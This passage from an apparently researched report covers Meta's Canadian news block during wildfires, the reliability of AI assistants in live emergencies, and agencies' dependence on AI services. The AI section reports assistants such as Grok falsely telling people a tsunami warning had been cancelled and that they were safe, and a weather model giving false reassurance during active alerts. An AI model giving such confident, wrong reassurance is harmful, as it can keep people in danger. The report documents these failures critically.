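The same study's best-known figure, 11 million fewer views of news a day, is much less certain. The researchers could count reactions but not views, so they multiplied the lost reactions by ratios from earlier American research, assuming 18 views for each reaction, comment or share on Facebook and 57 for each on Instagram. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (2024) also criticised the study for having no data on visits to news websites and apps. Without those figures, it can't show how much of the lost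 audience went to the outlets directly.

In the newest measurement, *The News Canadians Actually See* (2026), Lavigne, Park and colleagues followed 856 outlets on six social networks. In the six months after the block, engagement fell by 89 percent for outlets in rural areas and for those in mid-sized cities, compared with 48 percent for those in large cities. Some of that fall had other causes. Several big owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble in the same period, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's ranking of posts was making news less visible. But the collapse began within days of the block, which neither cause explains well.

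Other networks have not made up the difference outside the cities. By 2025 only 27 percent of rural outlets were active on X, half the share two years earlier, and fewer than 5 percent were on YouTube or on TikTok. Making video takes staff that a small newsroom may not have. One Kelowna publisher told rdnewsNOW that his company had lost 70 percent of its audience and half its revenue because of the block. These are the company's own figures, but a loss close to that size could leave fewer reporters to cover the next fire, which would also affect readers who never used Facebook.

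### Did the block harm evacuees?

Evacuees' complaints are good evidence that the block made information harder to find, but there is much less evidence that it delayed anyone's escape or led to an injury. Parker and colleagues relied on a Wired magazine article when they wrote that the loss of local news had "profound consequences" during the 2023 fires. Their own data were counts of posts and reactions, which could not show who learned of an evacuation order late.

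Reviews of the Northwest Territories evacuations found many other reasons for confusion. Cabin Radio's *Six takeaways from KPMG's review of Yellowknife's evacuation* reports that the consultancy KPMG, which reviewed the city government's response, named poor communication and a lack of clarity between government agencies as key concerns. Radio Canada International's *Poor communication caused confusion & stress in Yellowknife evacuation* describes the effect on residents. A separate review of the whole territory found missing plans and ineffective communication, according to Cabin Radio's *NWT's 2023 wildfire review calls for new approach to emergencies*. These reviews assessed governments, so they don't rule out that Meta's block contributed to the confusion, but they make it hard to blame the block alone.

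Researchers also disagree about whether rumours filled the gap. Parker and colleagues found that after the block, links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8 to 1.4 percent of all links in political groups. Blair Visscher, a master's student at UBC Okanagan, studied Facebook discussion of the Bush Creek East fire in British Columbia in August 2023. She found that 16.6 percent of it promoted conspiracy theories, compared with almost none during the 2016 Fort McMurray fire (UBC Okanagan News, *When the feed goes dark, distrust spreads as fast as the flames*, 2026).

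The two results can both be right. Parker's team counted links from a list of websites, so it would have missed false claims typed into comments. It also studied political groups across Canada, while Visscher studied people discussing one fire. Seven years passed between the two fires Visscher compared, which weakens her comparison. She says the block intensified a loss of trust that was already under way. Small newsrooms had shrunk, and the remaining reporters were quoting officials far more and residents less. In her sample of 109 articles, officials made up 27 percent of the people quoted in 2016 and 82 percent in 2023.

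Evidence from later fire seasons is thin. Lavigne and colleagues compared news organisations with political influencers across 135 major news events of all kinds between 2023 and 2025. News organisations received 88 percent of the two groups' combined engagement on TikTok and 68 percent on YouTube, but influencers received 89 percent on X. Many people evidently still turn to news organisations in a crisis when a platform carries their content. But the figures cover the whole country, so they are weak evidence of what a few thousand people under an evacuation order do.

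Charlebois (2026) reports in *B.C. fire evacuees find social media comfort amid official void about destruction* that people who had fled Summerland, British Columbia, in August 2026 watched videos from residents who had stayed behind. One man filmed himself riding an electric bike through smoky but apparently undamaged streets. The evacuees' main complaint was that officials had not told them whether their homes were standing, so Summerland is weak evidence against Meta. News links on Facebook might still have helped if reporters had been able to get into the town.

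The measurements indicate that the block cut local outlets off from most of their social media audience and made checking a warning slower for evacuees who were used to getting news on Facebook. It is unknown whether the block put anyone in greater physical danger.

### Does the block still stand?

Meta was still blocking news in Canada in November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). The block has now been in place for four fire seasons.

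Meta's block on news in Canada may end soon. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, said in early November that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Shankar (2026), in *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*, reports that she expected trade talks between Canada and the United States to settle the matter. But Curran has an interest in sounding confident, and Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads her remarks as an attempt to pressure the Canadian government.

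Two weeks later Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Meta and the government had been close to a deal before the trade talks collapsed in August. Under the terms reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money to newsrooms. In return, the government would exempt Meta from the Online News Act. The culture minister, Marc Miller, declined to discuss the negotiations with Meta.

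Paul Deegan, who leads the publishers' association News Media Canada, dismissed the report that a deal is near as a rumour in an email to the media-policy blogger howardalaw (*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). The blogger, who is fiercely critical of Meta, also notes that Canada's broadcasting regulator has had a legal challenge to the block for 290 days without ruling on it. A ruling could change the terms of any deal or make one unnecessary.

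### How a withdrawal differs from an outage

The table sets these three cases beside the CodeRED outage of November 2025.

| Case | Notice | What still worked | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's limit, 2023 | About ten weeks | Manual posts and up to 50 automated ones a day | 17 days for regional weather offices | The company exempted public agencies |
| Meta in Australia, 2021 | A threat, but no date | Ordinary posts; official pages after repairs | About a week | The government agreed to amend its bill |
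| Meta in Canada, from 2023 | Two months | Official pages, Safety Check and ordinary posts | More than three years so far | Still in force |
| CodeRED outage, 2025 | None | Nothing on the old platform | About five weeks in Weld County | The vendor moved customers to a new platform |

A withdrawal usually comes with some notice, which gives an agency time to prepare. On 7 April 2023, about a week before the limits took effect, the San Diego weather office told its followers to have other ways of getting warnings. But notice to an agency or a newsroom may never reach the public. In the 2026 survey by Lavigne and colleagues, only 41 percent of Facebook users and 26 percent of Instagram users knew that Canadian news outlets could not publish there. Someone who doesn't know about the block may see no news of a fire and conclude that there isn't one. Of those who did know, 45 percent said they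 had started going directly to news websites.

People miss the change partly because a company can withdraw part of its service and leave the rest running. During an outage, an app shows an error or won't load, which prompts people to look elsewhere. In Yellowknife, Facebook loaded normally and showed family photos and city announcements, but no news stories. Withdrawing only part of a service also has benefits. Official pages stayed open in Canada, and under Twitter's limit an office could still publish its most urgent posts if it chose them carefully.

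Meta can block news selectively, so it could probably have opened the pages of newsrooms in the evacuated areas for a few weeks during the fires. Parker and colleagues found a few news outlets that the block had missed, and howardalaw complains that Meta lets minor Canadian outlets post articles from the Canadian Press news agency.

Meta could have made an exception to its news block in August 2023 without owing publishers anything under the Online News Act, which was not yet in force, as Pascale St-Onge, then the heritage minister, pointed out. But an exception would have weakened the company's bargaining position by conceding that some news was too important to block. Making one has since become riskier for Meta. Parker and colleagues suggest that even users' screenshots of news might bring the company back within the law's scope, and deliberately restoring news during a fire would presumably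 do so more clearly.

A disaster puts pressure on both sides of a dispute like this. The company looks callous, and the government has to explain why it won't change a law that people blame for the lack of news. Twitter exempted weather offices from its limits after they told their followers about them, perhaps because it lost little by doing so. Australia's government made some concessions, and news returned within days. In Canada neither side has conceded, although provincial premiers and Indigenous groups asked Meta to suspend its news block during emergencies, according to Mount Royal University. Much of the harm from the delay falls on fire services and evacuees, who have no part in the talks.

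A withdrawal can be shorter than an outage. The tsunami centre regained its access in about a day, while some counties went without CodeRED for weeks. But unlike an outage, a dispute has no repair time that anyone can estimate. Curran hopes for a settlement by the end of 2026, but that depends on trade talks that cover much more than news, so an emergency manager planning for next summer can't count on it.

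A long withdrawal can also do damage that restoring the service doesn't repair. When Twitter lifted its limit, the weather offices still had their software and followers and could resume automatic posts. If Meta restores news in Canada, many of the 212 local outlets that stopped posting may have no staff left to run a Facebook page, and some have probably closed.

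## Can people rely on AI assistants during a live emergency?

AI assistants usually give sound general safety advice, such as what to do during an earthquake. They are less dependable on whether a warning is currently in force at a particular address, because they may not have the data. In the most direct test so far, a model that received live weather alerts never described conditions as calm during an alert, while the same model without them did so in more than a third of cases. But the test was small, and the person who ran it had also built the system.

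### How a fluent answer can be wrong about the present

A large language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so it has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Its answers are just as fluent when the information is old, so readers can't tell from the tone whether an answer is current. Most assistants can search the web for newer information, but they don't search for every question because searching costs money and slows the answer down. Software first determines whether a question needs a search, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

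On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the answer began "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days later, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had probably failed to search the first time.

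Perplexity, another assistant, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation. The company told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make the mistake. An assistant could make the same mistake about a sudden evacuation order, since the order would also be too recent to appear in the model's training data.

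A web search doesn't help if it returns an old page. Yesterday's list of evacuation zones may rank above today's, and the assistant may repeat it without giving its date.

A direct connection to official alerts avoids stale pages but can fail unnoticed. If the connection breaks, the software may treat the missing reply as an empty list of alerts, the same result it gets when no alerts are in effect. A feed can also return an empty list for places it does not cover. The US National Weather Service does not issue alerts for Chennai, India, so its feed would be empty for that city even during a cyclone. A model that receives only the empty list cannot tell these situations apart.

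### A test with real weather alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measures how often an AI assistant that lacks official alerts gives false reassurance, which means saying or implying that there is no alert or danger while an official alert is active. Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built Stormwise, a severe-weather assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, he compared Stormwise with a version that received only the season and the current weather. That version said there were no active alerts, although the Weather Service had issued two.

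To find out whether this was a fluke, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts in 61 US cities from 19 to 23 October 2026 and turned them into cases he could replay. Of the 117 cases, 69 had an active official alert, 32 had none, and 16 were in foreign cities that the Weather Service does not cover.

Fadurudeen ran every case through five versions of the assistant. The versions differed in whether the model received the alerts and in the prompt, which is the written instructions sent with each question. The production prompt is the one Stormwise normally uses. The neutral prompt omits the production prompt's instruction on what to do when there are no alerts. He then read all 342 answers to the cases with an active alert and classified them by hand.

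| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some level of alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the production prompt | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% |
| Alerts and a neutral prompt | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% |
| A neutral prompt without alerts | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% |
| The same, plus an instruction to disclose the gap | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% |
| Only a question about how to prepare | 0%, but it gave no guidance | Not measured |

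Given only a place name, the model responded in all 69 cases with a question about what the user was preparing for, so the zero in the last row is not a success.

The falsely reassuring answers described the weather as calm or unremarkable, or said there was no immediate threat. None flatly denied that an alert existed, as the one in Tucson had. The model probably based these answers on the current weather, since 21 of the alerts were for coastal hazards and 13 for floods, both of which can be dangerous under a clear sky. Users may also find this kind of answer harder to catch, because it makes no claim about alerts that would prompt them to check.

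Instructing the model to disclose that it had no access to live alerts did not solve the problem. The disclosure appeared in 12 of 69 answers, but another 31 were falsely reassuring, up from 26 without the instruction. That increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. This matters because a disclaimer is the cheapest fix for a company that does not want to connect its assistant to an alert feed.

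None of the 66 answers gave false reassurance, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 5.5 percent. Stormwise also had other problems. Three of the 66 answers mentioned the alert but played it down, and four dealt with a different hazard. In three more cases, Stormwise returned nothing. Fadurudeen suspects that these three answers hit a length limit, because the same cases nearly reached it when he ran them again. If so, the assistant was most likely to fail when the situation was complicated and needed the most explanation.

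### False alarms on quiet days

Giving the model the list of alerts was not enough to stop it from reporting danger when there were none. With the neutral prompt, it reported some level of danger in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert, even though it had received the correct, empty list. With the production prompt, it reported danger in none of them.

Part of the difference came from one sentence in the production prompt, which tells the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut the false alarms from 28 to 10. But removing it from the production prompt produced only one false alarm, so something else in Stormwise's normal instructions was also preventing false alarms.

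Most of these false alarms were mild. If we count only answers that rated the danger moderate or worse, the model with alerts and a neutral prompt had one false alarm in 32, compared with 15 for each of the two versions with the neutral prompt but no alerts. Fadurudeen did not test how people would react, and the research he cites is divided on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

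Test messages can also cause false alarms. The Weather Service sometimes sends test warnings through the same feed as real ones, with "Test" in the alert's status field. Fadurudeen initially built ten tsunami cases that all turned out to be tests, and he noticed only because the model recognised one as a test. He removed them from the study, but Stormwise did not check the status field, so it could still have presented a test tsunami warning to a user as real. A programmer who knows that the feed contains tests can fix this with a simple filter.

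### How far the weather results can be trusted

The finding that live alerts prevent false reassurance is convincing for this system, because the difference was large and each version was tested on the same cases. The exact percentages are much less certain. The 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate weather events, and the computer recording the alerts was asleep for 77 percent of the period, so it missed many short-lived warnings. None of the alerts had the Weather Service's highest severity rating, "extreme", and almost none were for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or fire. During a hurricane, a model might be less likely to call conditions calm, or it might make the same mistake with worse consequences.

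All the answers came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they are weak evidence about assistants from other companies. Fadurudeen alone classified them, and he had entered Stormwise in a contest with prize money. He hid the labels showing which version had produced each answer, but the text often revealed it. On his first reading he counted false reassurance in six of Stormwise's 66 answers, or 9.1 percent. He then wrote more detailed categories, under which the count fell to zero because those six answers had acknowledged the hazard. The change is defensible, but a second reader with no stake in the system might have classified the answers differently. Fadurudeen reports all of this and is releasing the answers so others can check them.

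The researcher also tried to detect false reassurance automatically, using a program that searched the answers for telltale phrases. By the program's count, the instruction to disclose the gap cut false reassurance from 21.7 to 5.8 percent, but the program caught only four of the 57 cases he found by reading. Researchers or companies that relied on a similar program could wrongly conclude that an assistant was safe.

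### What access to fire records changed

Giving a model the right data also worked well in a larger test. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 156 questions about 2.3 million records of past wildfires. Without access to the records, the best model answered 16 percent correctly. When the models could search the database, they scored between 88.5 and 100 percent.

The two models that anyone can download gave 35 wrong answers between them, and in 30 of those the model had guessed the database's date format. A search with dates in the wrong format can miss the right records or find none. In a live emergency, a similar mistake could lead an assistant to report no warning when one was active, even though the feed was working and contained the alert.

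Those two models also did worse when the questions used everyday words instead of the database's terms, although only one of the drops was clearly larger than chance would explain. The four commercial models scored at least 99 percent with either wording. But they were searching a fixed copy of old records, which is easier than keeping up with alerts that officials issue, change and cancel within hours.

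### The tsunami warnings of July 2025

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's east coast led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Hawaii's warning began at 2:43 p.m. That evening Grok, an xAI assistant that replies to people who tag it on X, wrote that officials had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". The waves did not reach the islands until later in the evening, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*.

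Grok made this mistake repeatedly and cited sources that did not support its claims. Yet four minutes after one of the false posts, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Two neighbours asking at almost the same time could have received opposite answers. The correct answer suggests that Grok had access to current information, so a lack of data probably does not fully explain the mistake.

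People also complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above search results, gave wrong information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong" but had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so people who searched normally may not have seen it.

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that Search updates quickly as new pages appear and now showed a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. He did not say whether the summaries had been wrong or how many people had seen them. Still, displaying the official alert is a sensible remedy, because the warning centre writes it, not a model. X did not answer questions about the errors. Grok replied to one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but the same model generated that reply, and it did not commit the company to anything.

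The tsunami caused no major damage, and the newspaper did not identify anyone who stayed in danger because of a false answer. But people do sometimes act on what an assistant tells them. In *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*, Williams (2026) reported that three novice hikers were rescued from Mount Shasta in California after using Google's Gemini to help plan their trip.

### California's fire chatbot

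Ask CAL FIRE, the chatbot on the website of California's firefighting agency, is closer to an official source than Grok is. It takes its answers from the agency's own pages, which should keep out rumours. When it launched in May 2025, the California Governor's Office promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025).

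CalMatters reporters tested it that spring and found that some of those answers were out of date. According to The Markup, they asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, and the chatbot gave a figure of 50 percent from 10 June, which it called the latest update. By then the figure was six days old and firefighters had contained 85 percent of the fire. The error made the fire seem worse than it was, but if the fire had grown over those six days, an old figure would have made it seem safer than it was.

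Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. A question about an "evacuation kit" produced a list of supplies, but one about a "go bag" produced only a link or a reply expressing uncertainty. Someone packing in a hurry is unlikely to try several phrases.

The chatbot's largest gap was that it could not tell people about evacuation orders. Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to do so. He said his team of about four had tested the chatbot before launch and was improving it by studying the questions people asked, and he called for patience. He suggested that if a fire had no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer that there don't appear to be any evacuations.

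That answer would be useful only if the chatbot had checked a current list of orders. In California, the county sheriff usually issues them, so an order may not yet be on the state agency's website. If the chatbot searched only that website and found nothing, Sanchez's wording would falsely reassure the user. Assistants could avoid this by following Fadurudeen's recommendation to distinguish between finding no alert and not having checked.

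Cal Fire has since described the tool more carefully. In an undated Instagram post that was online by August 2026, it recommended the chatbot for information on preparedness and active fires, but told people to follow their sheriff and local agencies for evacuation orders. No published retest shows whether the chatbot's fire updates have become more current. The reporters did find that it answered basic questions about the agency and active fires correctly and never made up an answer.

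### How well do assistants with live search do?

The largest recent test of assistants with live search used ordinary news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six models over two weeks in February. Each question came from a BBC story published the same day. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6 percent, followed closely by Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 85 percent and an older OpenAI model 69 percent.

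These results are much better than the tsunami errors would suggest, and Grok's score makes it hard to call that assistant generally unreliable. But people in an emergency don't get a list of possible answers. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from about 87 to about 70 percent.

More than 70 percent of the errors came from searches that found nothing useful or found a page on the same subject with different details. When a model found the right page, it nearly always read it correctly. Many failed searches were for very local details, so assistants may do poorly in emergencies, when people usually want to know about one road or shelter. Search engines also find BBC stories easily, but they may have more trouble finding an order that a county posts in the middle of the night on a page that few sites link to.

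Citations were little help in spotting mistakes. GPT-5 cited a web page in nearly every answer but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third. A link still helps someone who opens it and reads the time on the official notice.

Accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a small false detail. Four of the models scored between 88 and 96 percent on normal questions, but between 19 and 70 percent on altered ones. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) adds that Gemini 3 Pro detected 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Frightened people can easily include false details in their questions. A resident who misheard a neighbour might ask which roads reopened after the evacuation order ended, even though the order is still in force.

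NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported better results in August. The assistants did surprisingly well on questions such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Fact-checkers had already written about the false stories NPR chose, so a search could turn up a correction, but in a live emergency nobody will yet have fact-checked a false belief about one canyon road. Newer models may also explain part of the difference, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released some since February.

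In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride found a similar weakness with vague questions. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews about the magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu, California, on 12 September 2024. The answers were accurate when the question gave the date and magnitude. When it asked only what people could learn from "the Malibu earthquake", ChatGPT described damage from a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in March 2024 that never happened. It had drawn on a detailed, news-like web page about the invented earthquake. Claude answered that it did not have enough information.

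The researchers asked their questions well after the earthquake, so they did not test how the assistants would have done during the first few minutes. Less reporting was available then, so an invented story might have been more prominent in the search results.

### Where assistants can help

In the Malibu comparison, the assistants did best on general safety advice. Stanley and colleagues rated this advice, including the instruction to drop, cover and hold on, highly accurate and mostly thorough. It did not account for the user's location or for hazards an earthquake can set off, such as fires and landslides. Most of this advice stays the same from year to year, so people can ask for it long before they need it, and a model can give it without live data.

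AI assistants could give some of this help without a network. *HandsOnAid* (2026) describes a small first-aid model, trained on 5,550 questions and answers, that runs on a phone. A medical professional checked 40 of its answers and gave them scores close to those from larger AI models that also graded them. Such a model could explain how to treat a burn when cell towers are down, but it would have no information about a new evacuation order.

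Translation may be the clearest benefit of AI assistants during an emergency. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of wireless alerts and of state and county evacuation orders are in English only, while 25.7 million US residents have limited English. It describes a system that uses a phone's location, federal weather data and fire boundaries from the app Watch Duty to give directions around the fire and a checklist in the user's language. The system's developers found that most commercial navigation services returned routes through areas they had been told to avoid, so the directions could be as valuable as the translation.

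Suzgun and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution about other languages. Every model did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent elsewhere. The models wrote good Hindi but often answered from English pages that gave different facts. This should matter less if the user pastes in the official alert and asks only for a translation, because the model then has the right text. It could still mistranslate a street name or a word such as "warning", and a user who can't read the original would not notice.

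AI assistants can also explain an alert in plain words. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that emergency managers tend to write in jargon. A resident can ask what "shelter in place" means without relying on the assistant to know whether the instruction is still in force. To find out whether it is, they need to check the agency's page or call a local number.

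### How an assistant's error differs from a rumour

During the July 2025 tsunami, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views while Grok told people that the danger had passed, according to Beaty (2025) in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*. The videos could have made people panic or doubt real footage, and Grok's answers could have kept them near the shore.

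Rumours often spread faster than corrections. Beaty cites research showing that Twitter users shared false news 70 percent more often than accurate news, and that half of the activity on a viral post can be over in less than two hours. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that emergency managers can't keep up. But they can at least see a public rumour, quote it and explain what is wrong with it.

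Most answers from an assistant appear only on one person's screen, so the county doesn't know what they say and can't correct them. Reporters discovered Grok's mistakes because Grok posts its replies in public. If ChatGPT had made the same mistakes in thousands of private conversations, only OpenAI would have had the full record, just as only Google had the records of its missed earthquake alerts in Turkey. Outsiders can't reliably reconstruct such errors afterwards, since Stanley and colleagues could not get the same answers twice.

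An assistant's error can also reach many people without anyone sharing it. If its alert feed fails, everyone who asks about that area is at risk of the same false reassurance within minutes. People normally check a warning by asking someone else, but if a resident and her brother both consult the same assistant, they have checked only one source. A second assistant is a better check, though not a fully independent one. On the Hindi questions, models from four companies often gave similar wrong answers, apparently because their searches favoured the same English pages.

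AI assistants can also repeat rumours, and people can spread the assistants' mistakes. ChatGPT repeated someone's made-up claim about an earthquake, and an Alabama emergency manager published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic during Hurricane Isaias, which gave the chatbot's mistake official authority.

Companies have one advantage over officials trying to correct a rumour, because once a company finds the fault, it can repair the feed or show the official alert to everyone who asks from then on. This doesn't help someone who asked ten minutes earlier, read that there was no immediate threat and went back to bed, unless the company also sends them a correction.

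## What would agencies lose if an AI provider failed or withdrew?

An agency that lost its AI provider during a disaster could still send official alerts, because officials decide whether to send them and neither IPAWS nor cell broadcast needs a language model. It would mostly lose time, and it might lose the ability to warn people in some languages. No known disaster has struck while an authority was cut off from a model it used to write alerts. The closest evidence comes from two interruptions in the United States. The National Weather Service had no automated translation for most of April 2025, and many federal agencies cut off access to Anthropic's models within hours or days in early 2026.

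### Drafting alerts

Emergency managers often have to write many versions of the same warning. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, describes staff preparing long and short wireless alerts, a broadcast message, texts and social media posts, all with different rules. Its example of a bad alert, from a train derailment exercise, tells people near an ammonia leak to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning "shelter in place", or stay indoors. A language model can put such a message into plain words and cut it to each length within seconds.

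Much of this use is probably informal. Most emergency management agencies don't let employees use generative AI, but Bittle reports that most experts in the field think state and local staff already use it widely. Nobody has counted how many do, since employees have little reason to report breaking a rule.

In one such case, during Hurricane Isaias, an emergency manager in an Alabama county wanted people to focus on the local danger, so he published a graphic he had asked a chatbot to help with. It showed where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow band of extremely strong wind. A meteorologist noticed the error and phoned Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. Myers told Bittle that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but that the graphic was not meteorologically accurate. Her account is second-hand and doesn't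 establish whether anyone acted on the graphic.

Informal use also makes it harder to know what an agency would lose. A chatbot that an employee uses through a personal account appears in no contract or emergency plan. If it stopped working during a storm, the agency's managers might not know anyone had been relying on it.

*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on workshops with American emergency managers, describes agencies using AI to plan evacuation routes, improve forecasts and get information out faster. Most of the managers remained wary, partly because they could not see how the systems reached their answers. Researchers are still adding tools, including one that sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need (Texas A&M Stories, *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis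 communication*, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that models can draft good alerts. For *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about 100,000 warnings for nearly 18,000 emergencies taken from FEMA's archive of past alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. The model received a list of events in order, advice on tone and FEMA's safety instructions for that kind of emergency. Two experts in crisis communication read 1,000 of the warnings and found that five gave wrong advice and 38 needed small edits, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

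One wrong instruction in 200 messages is a good rate if somebody checks each draft before sending it, but a poor one if the system sends messages by itself. The test was also easier than a real emergency, when reports arrive out of order and contradict each other. The experts judged only the quality of the messages, so the result doesn't show how much longer a county would take to write them without the model.

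In Austin, Texas, university researchers working with the city ran AI-written and human-written messages as Facebook advertisements in February 2025 to compare them. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, the AI-written messages caused more concern and people often found them more credible, while the human-written messages made people feel safer. More concern may be useful if it leads people to prepare, but the researchers measured clicks, comments and likes, which don't show whether anyone prepared. The team was also building a multilingual emergency chatbot, which still needed the city's approval in September 2025.

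### Translation and the lapse of April 2025

The interruption of the National Weather Service's official automated translation is the best-documented loss of an AI service in public warning. Staff used to translate forecasts and warnings by hand, which the agency called labour-intensive and unsustainable. Lilt, an AI company, took over in late 2023. The agency says an office first issues its text in English, and Lilt's models then translate it automatically for a website that the agency still labels experimental. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters helped train the models. By the agency's own assessment, the translations are highly accurate and save its forecasters time.

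The contract expired on 1 April 2025, according to Miami New Times, and the translations stopped. O'Malley (2025), in *National Weather Service no longer translating products*, reported that the agency described this as a pause after the contract "lapsed" and would not say more. Grist's *The National Weather Service reinstated translation alerts* says instead that the agency decided not to renew. A lapse could be a missed deadline rather than a deliberate withdrawal, but in either case readers who needed Spanish or Vietnamese lost the translations.

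On 24 April the Weather Service's parent agency announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected translation to resume by the end of 28 April, according to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025). The gap lasted almost four weeks, though English warnings continued. During that time flash floods hit parts of Louisiana, and a photograph in Newsday (2025) shows a tornado just north of Omaha, Nebraska, on 17 April. It is not known how many people missed a warning they would have read in translation, or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

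e-mc2.gr's *What Happens When Emergency Alerts Don't Alert Everyone?* cites research suggesting that a lack of timely, translated alerts contributed to deaths in Texas during a severe winter storm in 2021. A month after the Weather Service's translations returned, members of Congress asked the agency how it would keep them running without interruption and requested a reply by 1 August (Office of Rep. Barragan, *Letter to NWS re Language Access in Weather Alerts and Forecasts*, 2025).

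Local authorities have a harder time because they must translate their own evacuation orders. Carson MacPherson-Krutsky of the University of Colorado Boulder and her colleagues surveyed more than 200 officials and found that they were willing to translate alerts, but many lacked the money, training, staff or software. An AI translator helps most in places with these shortages, but if it stops working, they are unlikely to have anyone available to translate.

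### Dispatch audio and emergency calls

Some apps use AI to turn police and fire radio traffic into public alerts. On 30 January 2026, people around Frederick, Colorado, received a notification that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown, but the crews were holding a drill. The local fire district said an emergency notification app had misinterpreted the radio traffic, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026), which does not name the app.

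CrimeRadar, an app that summarises dispatch audio with AI, made similar mistakes nearby. It reported an apartment fire in Longmont, although the linked recording gave no location and the city knew of no such fire. In Boulder it reported that a firefighter had gone to hospital after a medical emergency, on a day when no Boulder firefighter was injured. Jamie Barker of Boulder Fire-Rescue said the app had misheard the radio, summarised it wrongly and then added an assumption. Even an accurate summary can mislead, because crews talk about what they have been told before they arrive and can check it.

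CrimeRadar puts a disclaimer above each summary, but users see it only after opening the alert, so someone who only reads the notification on a locked phone may never see it.

A false alert also makes work for officials. In autumn 2025 Nextdoor, which gets alerts from an AI service called Samdesk, reported an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder. Worried residents called the dispatch centre. The police said the AI had picked up an old post. Nextdoor has since added checks for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires and given local agencies a map where they can flag errors.

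None of these apps belongs to an agency, so a fire department would lose little if they shut down. Residents would lose early reports that are sometimes wrong. But the apps' mistakes may also leave other people with less information. The fire district in Frederick sensibly plans to hold its drills on a channel that doesn't air publicly. If departments move real incidents off public channels as well, the human listeners behind apps such as Watch Duty will also hear less.

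FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the Seattle Fire Department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023. A 2019 memo had warned that callers' accents, disabilities or race could bias such technology, and the department started using it without addressing the warning. Experts now want the department to suspend the tool until a public evaluation is complete. Without that evaluation, it is hard to know whether losing the tool would harm callers.

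Some companies sell voice agents that answer non-emergency lines, where people report noise or abandoned cars. The agents' main benefit is to free dispatchers for 911 calls. If an agent failed in a storm, the non-emergency calls would go back to the same dispatchers when both lines were busiest. There is no good public evidence of how these agents perform in a disaster.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

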